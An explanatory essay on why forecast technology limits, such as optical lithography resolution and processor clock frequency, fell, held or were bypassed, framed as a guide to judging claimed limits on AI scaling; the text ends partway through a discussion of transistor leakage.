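# Why some predicted technology limits fell and others held, and what this says about claimed AI limits

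## What a predicted limit is and how to tell whether it fell

A predicted limit, or "wall", is a value or date beyond which someone forecast that a named quantity would not improve. In 1977, specialists in optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto chips with light, expected their method to stop at features about 1.44 micrometres wide, but by 1994 the expected limit had moved to about 0.2 micrometres (Henderson, *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, 1994). In 1995, an Intel researcher warned that the wires on a chip were becoming the main limit on processor speed, and Markov confirms in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014) that wires did overtake transistors as the main source of delay. Both forecasts came from experts, so how could anyone have told at the time which one would hold?

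The same puzzle now comes up with AI, where people claim that training data is running out, that computing power cannot keep growing, and that larger training runs no longer bring worthwhile gains. Predictions about older technologies are easier to check because most of the outcomes are known.

### Methods, functions and three outcomes

A *function* is what users want done, such as computing faster or turning fuel into electricity. A *method* is one way of doing it, such as raising a processor's clock frequency (the number of ticks per second that pace its circuits). In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern illustrates the difference with flight. A critic of the Wright brothers could have correctly said that their approach would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but would have been wrong to conclude that people would never fly.

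A predicted limit *fell* if the named quantity passed the predicted value. It *held* if the quantity stopped at or near that value. Engineers *bypassed* it if it held for the original method but another method performed the same function beyond the limit. For example, physics limited how small vacuum tubes could get, but computers kept improving because transistors replaced the tubes.

Whether a predicted limit fell depends on which quantity the forecaster named. Processor clocks stalled at around 3 to 4 GHz, and manufacturers then put several processor cores on each chip. Someone worried about heat in 2000 could have made a good forecast by predicting that clock frequency would stop near 4 GHz, or a bad one by predicting that processors would stop getting faster.

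Some evidence suggests that performance of a function keeps improving as one method replaces another. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, assembled more than a century of data on how well people store, transport and transform energy, regardless of the device used. Capability grew roughly exponentially, by 3 to 13% a year (against 19 to 37% for information technology), with no clear levelling off even when one technology displaced another. This fits the idea that most limits apply to particular methods rather than to the function itself. But the result also depends on the measure chosen. A percentage efficiency cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot pass 100, and Koh and Magee found energy measures harder to define than those for information.

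### Where limits come from

Some limits follow from a law of physics. For example, no choice of material or design can make a signal cross a chip faster than light.

Other limits are engineering projections. Someone takes the current design, assumes plausible values for its parts and works out how far it can improve. The projection may fail even if its physics is correct, because those values were guesses about what people would be able to build.

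Another kind of limit comes from using up a finite stock, such as oil. Computing has a stock limit too, at least in theory. Markov mentions the amount of material in the Earth's crust, of which computers use a tiny fraction. To assess a stock limit, one needs to know how much there is, how fast people are using it, and what counts as part of the stock. The last is harder to settle than one might expect, because a deposit too poor to extract today may be worth extracting at a higher price.

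Other limits come from cost or law. When Markov wrote, the cost of designing a chip had doubled within a few years, which made it too expensive for products with small markets. Governments can also create limits, for example by restricting who may buy advanced chips.

Real cases often mix these kinds of limit. Markov notes that near-term obstacles in chipmaking, whether in power, materials or laser sources, always involve costs. A rough way to separate the kinds is to imagine a budget ten times larger. A limit set by a law of physics would not change. A limit set by a finite stock may rise somewhat, and a cost limit may disappear. An engineering projection could go either way, which is partly why such projections are hard to judge.

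### Loose and tight limits

Even a limit derived directly from physics may never be reached in practice. Markov's review covers dozens of known limits on computing, from the diffraction of light to the theory of algorithms, and assesses how close each is to current practice. A limit is *tight* if it obstructs the long-term improvement of some key parameter, and *loose* if it is true but too remote to do so.

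The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived a spectacularly loose one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum energy for carrying out a logical operation in a given time:

E ≥ πħ / 2Δt

Here E is the average energy, Δt the time and ħ the reduced Planck constant. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. A one-kilogram computer has a total energy of mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which limits it to about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This is a limit on the function, whatever the method. Dividing the work among more circuits, for example, does not help, because each circuit then has less energy and runs proportionally slower.

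Lloyd's result is also nearly useless as a forecast. Markov takes it to mean that Moore's law, the periodic doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, could continue for another 150 years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes it to mean that the doubling cannot last past 2250, and concludes that limits this distant should have no meaningful effect on AI timelines. The two readings differ by most of a century, but both dates are too distant to matter to anyone planning a chip factory.

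Landauer's principle, from 1961, gives another loose limit. Erasing one bit must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum for a chip with a billion logic gates, each erasing one bit three billion times a second, is a little under a hundredth of a watt. When Markov was writing, chips had fewer than a billion gates and used as much as 100 watts, so the highest-power chips used at least ten thousand times the minimum.

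By contrast, Markov singles out a limit on parallel computing that Fisher published in 1988 as reasonably tight. Suppose a calculation needs T steps on one processor but can use an unlimited number of processors. Signals travel at a finite speed, so within t steps the final answer can draw only on processors within a distance proportional to t. Three-dimensional space has room for roughly t³ processors within that distance, each doing at most t steps, for a total of about t⁴. The parallel version therefore needs at least about the fourth root of T steps. Ignoring constants, a job of 10¹² steps still needs about a thousand steps in parallel, or about ten thousand on a flat chip, where the cube root applies. Designers meet this limit in practice, because many parallel programs spend their time waiting for data from elsewhere.

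Markov concludes that engineers can often get round the engineering limits of technologies already in use, that first-principles limits on energy and power are loose, and that reasonably tight limits are rare. This seems right, but it is a reviewer's judgement about one industry, not a count of cases. Technologies already in use are also a biased sample, because they reached the market only after their earlier obstacles were overcome.

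In 2014 the semiconductor industry's own roadmap projected that Moore's law would last another 10 to 20 years, on technological and economic grounds. That estimate is far more useful to forecasters than 150 years, but far less certain. Remote limits are still useful in long-range modelling. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that adapts Markov's table of limits, growth in hardware and software efficiency slows as each approaches its theoretical maximum.

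### Four questions to ask beforehand

A *marker* is a feature of a predicted limit that might show in advance whether the limit will hold. Four candidates come from this literature, and a forecaster could have asked about any of them without hindsight.

A predicted limit can apply to a function or only to one method of achieving it. Gwern accepts arguments from physics when they rule out the goal itself, for instance by showing that it is thermodynamically impossible. An argument against one method leaves open whether another would work. Even a mathematical proof can concern a different function from the one people care about. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever halt. Programmers still often work out whether a particular program will halt, and they don't need a method that works for every possible program.

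An *alternative pathway* is a separate variable or method that could improve the function if the current one stalls. Gwern argues that the number of pathways matters because a technology needs only one to succeed, and fails only if they all fail. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a single approach has five necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of working, its chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The first calculation assumes that the approaches are independent, and five approaches that all need the same unavailable part amount to one approach. Gwern grants that some technologies do have such a bottleneck. The essay's example is a scheme for repeated selection of human embryos, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and has no obvious substitute for that step. Synthesising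 a genome from scratch, by contrast, could use any of several chemical methods.

Counting pathways is also limited by what forecasters can imagine. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) agrees that proving a technology will not arrive means ruling out every configuration, including those nobody has thought of yet, but it adds that forecasters can just as easily fail to imagine obstacles. So a long list of possible pathways should not, by itself, settle whether a technology will arrive.

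Exploring ways past a limit costs money, so someone has to expect a return. Markov attributes the industry's willingness to press on against rising costs partly to growing markets for electronics. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, a 1990s essay on the future of computing, treats whether new applications will keep funding the research that makes the next ones possible as the main uncertainty in its forecasts for 2047. Henderson points out that a predicted limit can be self-fulfilling if companies accept it and move their investment elsewhere, in which case nobody learns whether the old method could have been improved further.

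The remaining question is which assumptions the forecast rests on. The 1977 lithography figure, for example, assumed a particular type of lens and a particular margin of error in the factory. Markov sees understanding a limit's assumptions as a key to getting round it, and argues that a reasonably tight estimate should allow for optimisations that engineers have not made yet. Identifying these assumptions is hard because the ones that make a forecast wrong tend to be those that insiders no longer notice. Henderson found that lithography experts had come to mistake current performance for an absolute limit.

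The markers overlap. If a method has no alternatives, a limit on the method is in practice a limit on the function.

### How the cases were chosen

The evidence comes from four histories: optical lithography resolution, processor clock frequency, heat engine and solar cell efficiency, and United States oil production. Each includes a dated forecast and a known outcome. Some of the predicted limits fell, some held, and engineers bypassed others.

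The requirement of a clear forecast excludes even some forecasts that give a date. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* reports a prediction that improvement in chip density would "decline or end" in 2010. Density was still improving in 2014, but Markov described the scaling as having slowed by then. The forecast could be scored as a hit because improvement had slowed, or as a miss because it had not ended.

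These cases are not a random sample of predicted limits. Writers on forecasting tend to cite memorable failures, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing nuclear power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to two authors who had relied on a few such cases, warns against generalizing from a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Including limits that held helps, but we still cannot tell from four histories how often predicted limits fall.

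### Terms for the AI claims

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text during *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of their training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that needs the most computing power, occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers count the text in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

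*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In the usual version, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.3. No model reaches zero loss on ordinary text, because such text is never fully predictable.

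A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates loss to training compute, model size and amount of data. Researchers train a range of models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to models they have not built. The word "law" overstates how reliable such a formula is. Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and Markov cautions that empirical laws of this kind describe scaling while it is happening and may not apply later.

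## The resolution limit of optical lithography

Since the 1970s, specialists have repeatedly forecast how fine a pattern optical lithography could print before another technology had to replace it. They had an exact formula for this, which is still in use. Most of the forecasts failed because of the numbers people put into the formula.

### How light prints a circuit

A chipmaker coats a silicon disc, the *wafer*, with a light-sensitive chemical called a *resist*, and draws the pattern on a plate called a *mask*. A machine called an aligner shines light through the mask and focuses the image on the resist. A developing chemical then strips away the exposed resist, and the remaining resist shields parts of the wafer during the next manufacturing step. A chip of the early 1990s could need twenty rounds of this process, each lined up precisely with the one before.

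Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so an aligner's most important property is the smallest feature it can print. The aligners of the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed features 10 to 15 micrometres (µm) wide. By 1994, according to Henderson, a production machine sold for two to three million dollars and printed lines well under 1 µm.

Light spreads out when it passes through small openings, and this sets how fine an image a lens can form:

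resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

*Resolution* is the width of the smallest feature the machine can focus, so a smaller value is better. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the *numerical aperture*, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It equals n sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer (about 1 for air). k₁ is a dimensionless number that accounts for everything else, including the chemistry of the resist, the design of the mask and how well the factory controls the process.

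A second formula gives the *depth of focus*, the distance above and below the wafer surface within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k₂ × λ / NA²

k₂ is another process constant, which Henderson sets at 0.5. Wafers are never perfectly flat, so a factory needs some depth of focus as a margin of error. This makes a wider lens costly. Doubling NA halves the feature size but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter, whereas halving the wavelength halves both.

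### Rebuilding the 1977 forecast

Before the 1977 forecast, a 1975 paper said that diffraction generally limited practical optical production to lines wider than 5 µm. Lin quotes it in *Marching of the microlithography horses*, a 2007 history written at the chipmaker TSMC, and guesses that its author was thinking of machines that held the mask close to the wafer and used no lens. Another paper in the same 1975 journal issue reported features of 0.5 µm, printed with light at a wavelength of 250 nanometres (nm).

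The forecasters of 1977 assumed a lens, with k₁ of about 1 and NA of at most about 0.167. The aligners of the time used 436 nm light, so the smallest feature was 0.436 / 0.167, or about 2.6 µm. Experts thought it would be hard to use wavelengths below 240 nm, where the smallest feature would be 0.240 / 0.167, or about 1.44 µm. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, so the experts expected one or the other to take over.

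Most of this forecast depends on the figure of 0.167. Semiconductor manufacturers then wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution. Written out, the requirement is

k₂ × λ / NA² = 3 × k₁ × λ / NA

Dividing both sides by λ and multiplying by NA² leaves k₂ = 3 × k₁ × NA, so

NA = k₂ / (3 × k₁) = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167

The wavelength cancels, so the ceiling on NA is the same for any light source. The 3 in the formula describes only how much error factories of the period could tolerate, though the ceiling may have looked like a law of optics because it didn't depend on wavelength.

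Suppose a factory can manage with a depth of focus r times the resolution. The widest usable lens then has NA = k₂ / (r × k₁), and substituting this into the first formula gives the finest feature:

smallest feature = r × k₁² × λ / k₂

With r = 3 and 240 nm light, the smallest feature is 1.44 µm. With r = 1, which Henderson reports as leading practice by 1994, the permitted NA rises to 0.5 and the smallest feature falls to 0.48 µm. That is a threefold reduction with the same light and resist. A lower k₁ both sharpens the image and permits a wider lens, so lowering it to 0.8 as well brings the limit to about 0.31 µm, provided someone can build the lens.

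There was also a mechanical reason to believe in an NA limit of 0.167. The dominant aligners of 1974 to 1980 focused light with curved mirrors, and the NA of this design was very hard to raise (Lin puts its limit at 0.18). Glass lenses did not have that limit. According to Lin, Canon introduced a machine with an NA of 0.2 in 1973 and one with 0.31 in 1975. Henderson dates the introduction of glass-lens aligners to 1978 and their wide acceptance to 1980, so the Canon machines may have drawn little notice. Still, someone checking the forecast in 1977 could have found a lens that already exceeded the forecast limit. It would have been less obvious that factories could use such a lens, because at k₁ = 1 an NA of 0.31 leaves a depth of focus only 1.6 times the resolution.

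Lin's figures for the 1980s show how much the lens mattered. With k₁ at 0.8, a mirror system with an NA of 0.18 resolved 1.6 µm using 365 nm light, and 1.1 µm at best using 254 nm light. A glass lens with an NA of 0.28 resolved 1.25 µm using 436 nm light. So the better lens, even with the old light, resolved almost as fine a detail as the mirror system did at a much shorter wavelength.

### Why the limit moved

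Henderson collected research costs and sales figures for every commercial aligner project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry, including the senior design engineer of each project where possible. People who knew the history then corrected the written account. The study is good evidence about what engineers believed and what changed afterwards, but weaker evidence about technologies in general, since it covers one industry, chosen because its old method had lasted unexpectedly long.

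The study traces the failure of the forecast to three developments. Lenses improved far more than experts had thought possible in a science they considered mature. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s and made advances in lens design that took years to reach their Western rivals. Chipmakers also became better at using the machines. As depth of focus grew scarce, they put more work into managing it, and the required ratio fell from 3:1 to about 1:1. Finally, better resists, better masks and tighter process control brought k₁ down from 1.0 to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research.

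Of the three causes, only the lenses were part of the aligner itself. The other two came from chemical suppliers and customers, so a forecaster who knew everything about aligners could still have missed them. Henderson takes this as evidence against writers who thought that physics could reveal a technology's limits in advance.

Experts kept treating the factory's margin of error as more fixed than it was. By 1994, with the expected limit down to about 0.2 µm, industry experts again expected another technology to replace optical lithography for the most advanced chips within three or four years. Lin had been bolder in 1987, when the industry was printing 0.75 µm, and wrote that 0.18 µm was "not impossible". Lin later called even this too pessimistic, because it did not anticipate a polishing technique that flattens the wafer between steps. Polishing cut the depth of focus that factories needed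 from 650 nm to less than 200 nm.

### X-rays and electron beams

Investment in X-ray and electron-beam lithography began before 1970, and at least one company was using electron beams for limited production by 1977. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Both methods could print very fine features, but neither replaced light in mass production.

There was no imaging lens for the X-rays used in this work, which had a wavelength of about 1 nm, so the mask had to sit within about 20 µm of the wafer and its pattern had to be as small as the finished circuit. Optical machines of the period could shrink the mask's image by a factor of four or five, which also shrank any errors in the mask. In Lin's example, errors in line width total 9% of the feature size with fourfold reduction and 17% without it.

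IBM put great effort into these problems. Lesoine and Leavey (1998), in *IBM advanced lithography facility*, describe five years of work at East Fishkill, New York, with a ring of circulating electrons that gave off X-rays as magnets bent their path. The source was available about 99% of the time. The team printed 175 nm memory test patterns with yields comparable to those of optical batches, and demonstrated lines of 100 and 70 nm. The 70 nm lines needed a gap of only 10 µm, but the team sometimes found particles 30 µm high. It built a laser tool to remove them one at a time. Lesoine and Leavey concluded that X-rays were the most likely successor to conventional lithography. They worked on the programme themselves, but their results do show that the method could print fine features. *IBM using 1X x-ray lithography* (1998), in the trade newsletter The Chip Insider, was less positive about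 production. It reported that IBM could align successive layers of a 150 nm processor to within 50 nm, which the newsletter considered marginal.

An electron beam draws a pattern spot by spot, which is much slower than exposing the whole pattern at once with a flash of light. Adding more electrons does not help much because they repel each other. In 2002, machines that wrote directly on wafers could still process only a few wafers an hour. Electron beams are still used to make masks, where slow writing matters less because each mask prints many wafers.

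Resor (2002) reported in *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit* that X-rays and a method using ion beams had dropped out of contention within the previous two years. SCALPEL, a scheme for projecting electrons through a mask, ended in 2001.

The rivals lost partly because optical lithography kept improving. The designers of the first X-ray aligners aimed for features of 1 to 1.5 µm, which would have beaten the optical limit expected in 1977. By 1994 an X-ray machine had to come close to 0.1 µm to be worth buying. *Limits of Lithography* (2001), a Bell Labs paper, says that no rival had succeeded, largely because another small improvement to optical equipment had always cost less than replacing it. Each generation of chips needed only one such improvement, while switching to a rival required new sources, masks and resists all at once.

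### The roadmap of 2001

Resor recalls that in 1998 the industry still expected optical lithography to last only two more generations, at 0.15 and 0.13 µm, and to need a successor for 0.10 µm. Four years later, machines using 248 nm light were printing 0.13 µm features, and machines using 193 nm light were ready for 0.10 and 0.09 µm.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a fifteen-year plan that chipmakers and their suppliers used to coordinate research, moved the predicted end of optical lithography to 45 nm. Its *Lithography* (2001) predicted that optical methods would last through the 65 nm generation, due in 2007, but described the 45 nm generation, due in 2010, as "beyond the capabilities of optical lithography". These figures are the *half pitch* of memory chips, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern, or roughly the width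 of one line. The candidates to replace optical lithography included extreme ultraviolet light, electron projection and writing without masks. According to the document, the industry could not afford to develop the full equipment for several of them.

Levinson, the group's American chairman, wrote in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (2002) that a successor would be necessary "without some invention" that significantly changed optical practice. His slides, *Overview of Lithography* (2003), go through the formula term by term.

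The slides put the lower bound for k₁ at 0.25, a limit set by the wave nature of light. A lens forms its finest stripes when two beams reach the wafer from opposite edges of the lens's cone of light. The overlapping beams produce stripes spaced λ / (2 × NA) apart, and half that spacing is 0.25 × λ / NA. Better masks and resists can bring k₁ closer to 0.25 but cannot get finer stripes through the lens in one exposure. Levinson considered 0.3 more realistic.

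The slides give a lower bound of 157 nm for the wavelength. Light has to pass through the mask, and fused silica, the usual material, quickly becomes opaque at shorter wavelengths. Calcium fluoride stays transparent but expands 38 times as much when it warms, which would shift the pattern too far.

The slides put a question mark under NA. In air, a lens's NA is the sine of an angle, so it must be below 1, and the highest value reached was 0.93. With 157 nm light and a k₁ of 0.3, an NA of 0.93 gives a resolution of about 51 nm. The roadmap's doubts about 45 nm were therefore reasonable for lenses working in air.

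### Water and repeated exposures

Engineers got past this limit by replacing the air between the lens and the wafer with a liquid. Because NA is n sin θ, the liquid's higher refractive index raises NA without changing the angle. Microscopists had put oil between lens and specimen since the nineteenth century, so the principle was familiar, but the 2001 roadmap did not list *immersion* lithography among its options. The difficulty was doing it in a factory, where the wafer moves quickly under the lens and a bubble can ruin the image.

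Semiconductor Digest's *Will new technical solutions help lithographers in the future?* (2004) noted that immersion had entered the roadmap by the 2003 edition. Chipmakers skipped 157 nm light and instead put water under 193 nm lenses, which raised NA to 1.35. At k₁ = 0.3, the formula then gives 43 nm. TSMC demonstrated the technique on working circuits in 2004. Lin reports that by 2007 the company was processing hundreds of wafers a day for its 45 nm generation, with fewer than ten defects per wafer. The industry also used optical lithography for the 32 nm generation, so the limit forecast in 2001 did not hold.

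Resor predicted in 2002 that light would print the 45 nm generation in 2007. It did, but not at the 157 nm wavelength the prediction relied on. The protective film for 157 nm masks lasted only a few wafers at the time and needed to last about a hundred times longer. This gives some support for counting the possible ways past a limit rather than relying on one of them, though Resor's list did not include the one that worked.

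One forecast from the period held. Levinson estimated in his slides that immersion could not resolve features below about 36 nm, assuming k₁ = 0.3, 157 nm light and an NA of 1.3. Chipmakers adopted immersion machines with 193 nm light and an NA of 1.35. Their theoretical minimum is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, also about 36 nm, so they cannot print lines any closer together in a single exposure.

Chipmakers bypassed that limit by using more than one exposure. To make lines with a half pitch of 20 nm, a factory can print every second line at a 40 nm half pitch and then print the missing lines in between. Each exposure stays within the bound on k₁, but the finished pattern is twice as dense as the pattern from either exposure alone. Engineers describe the result with an effective k₁ below 0.25. Lin's projection used 0.15, which gives a half pitch of 21 nm at an NA of 1.35.

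The method requires very accurate alignment and is expensive. Lin estimated that it nearly doubled the cost of lithography, compared it to the Concorde, and thought it might be worthwhile only in special cases. Chipmakers paid for it anyway. Flagello writes in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that by 2016 they were using immersion machines to print features one twentieth of the wavelength, or about 10 nm, on the critical layers of mass-produced chips. That is an effective k₁ of about 0.07. "Nobody predicted this," Flagello adds. Flagello worked for Nikon, which sold immersion machines, but the claim fits the forecasts above.

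### Extreme ultraviolet light

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of that used by immersion machines. At this wavelength, an NA of only 0.25 resolves 32 nm with k₁ at 0.59, a less demanding value than those optical engineers had reached years earlier.

Switching to EUV light meant changing almost everything else in the machine. No material is transparent enough at 13.5 nm to serve as a lens, so EUV machines use mirrors. The mask is also a mirror, and the machines work in a vacuum. Each mirror needs 40 to 50 pairs of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and still reflects at most about 70% of the light. After nine reflections, the minimum that Lin counts, about 4% is left. Other losses bring the total reduction between source and resist to about a thousandfold. Lin calculated that exposing a hundred wafers an hour with acceptably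 smooth lines would take a source of more than 800 watts.

Researchers had begun exploring EUV by 1989, aiming to use it for the 100 nm generation. Forecasters later expected it in mass production for the 45 nm generation. In 2016 Flagello still described its introduction as troubled by technical problems, and chipmakers began using it in volume only around the end of the 2010s. In the meantime, they relied on immersion and repeated patterning. If the industry had depended on EUV alone, the end of single-exposure optical printing would have held up chipmaking for years.

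The table applies the resolution formula to each step. The entries for 1977 and the 1980s, and most of those for 193 nm light and early EUV, use values from Henderson and Lin. The last two rows use an assumed k₁ of 0.33.

| Step | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k₁ | Feature size (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit forecast in 1977 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Glass lens, 1980s | 436 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 1,250 |
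| 193 nm light in air | 193 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 90 |
| 193 nm light in water | 193 | 1.35 | 0.31 | 45 |
| The same, with two exposures | 193 | 1.35 | 0.15 (effective) | 21 |
| EUV as planned in 2007 | 13.5 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 32 |
| EUV in production | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 13.5 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 |

Whether optical lithography reached a limit depends on how it is defined. Levinson's 2003 slides define it as printing with photons through a mask that transmits light, using optics that can shrink the image. Under this definition, wider lenses, shorter ultraviolet wavelengths, lower k₁ and water immersion all extended the old method, which passed the limits forecast in 1977 and 2001. Repeated patterning used the old machines with a different procedure to get around a limit that still holds for a single exposure. EUV replaced the method with one that uses reflective masks and required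 new sources, optics and resists. The 157 nm bound for transmitted light also held, since the optical machines in mass production never went below 193 nm.

A broader definition of "optical" would include EUV, because it obeys the same formula. The claim that optical lithography ended at 157 nm would then be false. Forecasts about printing finer circuits do not depend on the definition, and most chip buyers had no reason to care which kind of light printed their chips.

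### Where the limit stands in 2026

The newest machines, called High-NA EUV, raise the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55. In 2007 Lin doubted that anyone could design and build EUV mirrors with an NA of 0.45. In July 2026 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, announced that Intel was using them for selected layers of a laptop processor, with yields equal to those of ordinary EUV. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) calls this the first high-volume logic product made this way. By September Intel had processed more than a million wafers on the machines, a total that ASML (2026) says includes testing and research as well as production.

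The main doubt now is cost. A High-NA machine costs about $380 million, according to Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. It can print in one exposure what takes ordinary EUV machines several steps, so the cost comparison depends on how many steps a chipmaker saves. With today's standard masks it also covers only half the usual area at a time, so makers of large chips must either join two exposures or wait for larger masks. According to Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, TSMC considers the machines too expensive, and in July it was still evaluating them, as were Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten machines in operation at four customers in September and also expects adoption to depend on cost.

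Specialists are also asking again whether they have run out of wavelengths. In *Are there no more wavelengths?*, Hutcheson (2026) reports that the question came up at the field's main conference that year, and that there were both economic and technical reasons to think 13.5 nm might be the last. Speakers proposed shorter wavelengths and even beams of helium atoms, and one roadmap extended to 2040. Hutcheson had thought of light beyond EUV almost as a joke and came away less certain, but noted that much of the necessary equipment does not exist. The past failures of predicted limits are a reason to check the assumptions behind a claim that 13.5 nm is the end, but they do not refute it. A successor would need new sources, mirrors and resists, as EUV did, and EUV took about thirty years to develop.

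## The ceiling on processor clock frequency

For about thirty years, lithography made transistors smaller, which also made processor clocks faster. A faster clock speeds up every program without any change to the software. In the mid-2000s, clock frequencies almost stopped rising, although transistors kept shrinking.

### Two forecasts from Intel

In 1989, engineers at Intel used twenty years of trends to predict what a processor would be like in 2000. They expected about 50 million transistors, a clock speed above 250 MHz and more than 750 million instructions per second. The Pentium 4, which Intel released in November 2000, had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.4 or 1.5 GHz, according to Abort Retry Fail's *Intel and the New Millennium*. The forecast was close on transistors but about six times too low on clock speed.

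Patrick Gelsinger, one of the 1989 forecasters, made another forecast in a speech to chip engineers, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001). He predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations per second. This was less reckless than it now looks, because clock speeds had been almost doubling every two years, and five more doublings from 1.5 GHz would have given 48 GHz. A few years earlier, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, had predicted only 10 GHz for 2011 (Court Tech Bulletin, 2011).

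The table compares Gelsinger's forecast with the Core i7-980X, Intel's top desktop processor of 2010.

| | Forecast for 2010 | Core i7-980X |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1 billion | 1.17 billion |
| Clock | 20 to 30 GHz | 3.33 GHz |
| Operations per second | over 1 trillion | about 0.16 trillion at peak |

The transistor forecast was right again, but this time the clock forecast was six to nine times too high. Even IBM's z196 mainframe processor, which had an exceptionally fast clock for 2010, ran at 5.2 GHz. The forecast of a trillion operations per second is harder to judge, because Intel's chip fell well short but AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a graphics processor from 2009, could perform 2.7 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second. It did so with a clock of 850 MHz by running 1,600 small arithmetic units at once.

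Both clock forecasts may have been wrong because they were based on recent history. Gelsinger notes that clock frequencies had flattened in the mid-1980s, which would have lowered a trend line drawn in 1989. In the decade before 2001, they rose unusually fast, increasing fiftyfold.

Gelsinger's paper also contained a strong argument against its own clock figure. If transistor counts, chip sizes and clocks kept to their trends, processors would soon need far more power than any practical computer could supply or dissipate. "Business as usual" would not work, and designers would have to find other ways to improve performance. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* reports that Gelsinger warned the audience of chips as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade, and doubted that anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip. The paper does not explain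 how a processor could reach 20 GHz despite this.

### Heat in a shrinking transistor

Most of the useful power in a processor goes into switching transistors on and off:

switching power ∝ C × V² × f

C is the circuit's capacitance, the amount of electric charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, which sets how many switches happen each second. Each switch uses energy proportional to C × V², so cutting the voltage by 30% roughly halves that energy.

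Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM first worked out what happens to this power as transistors shrink. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), they proposed reducing every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. A new generation of chips typically shrinks each length to 0.7 of its old value. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor switches faster, so the clock frequency can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so about 2.04 times as many fit in the same space.

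| After a 0.7 shrink | Voltage also cut to 0.7 | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2.04 | × 2.04 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2.04 |

Under *Dennard scaling*, a chipmaker shrinks the transistors and cuts the voltage to match, so the chip holds twice as many transistors, each running 43% faster, and is no harder to cool. If the voltage stays fixed and the clock still speeds up, each shrink doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Even at a constant clock frequency, power per unit area grows by a factor of 0.7 × 2.04, or about 43% per generation, if every transistor stays in use.

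Chipmakers never followed the rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traces what they did instead. The industry escaped an earlier power crisis in the 1980s by switching from nMOS circuits to CMOS, which used about a tenth of the power. This saved so much power that designers kept the supply at 5 volts for four generations. Voltage then fell roughly in line with feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, which gives 1.3 volts for the 130 nm generation.

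Power per unit area still rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, making chips hotter even as their voltage fell. This happened because designers were doubling the clock frequency each generation, while Dennard's rules allow it to rise by a factor of only 1.4. They did this partly by *pipelining*, which divides each instruction into more, shorter steps so less has to happen in each tick.

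### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor in a processor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a *threshold voltage*. Below the threshold, a little current still gets through, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. This *subthreshold leakage* depends exponentially on the threshold:

leakage ∝ exp(−V_th / (n × kT/q))

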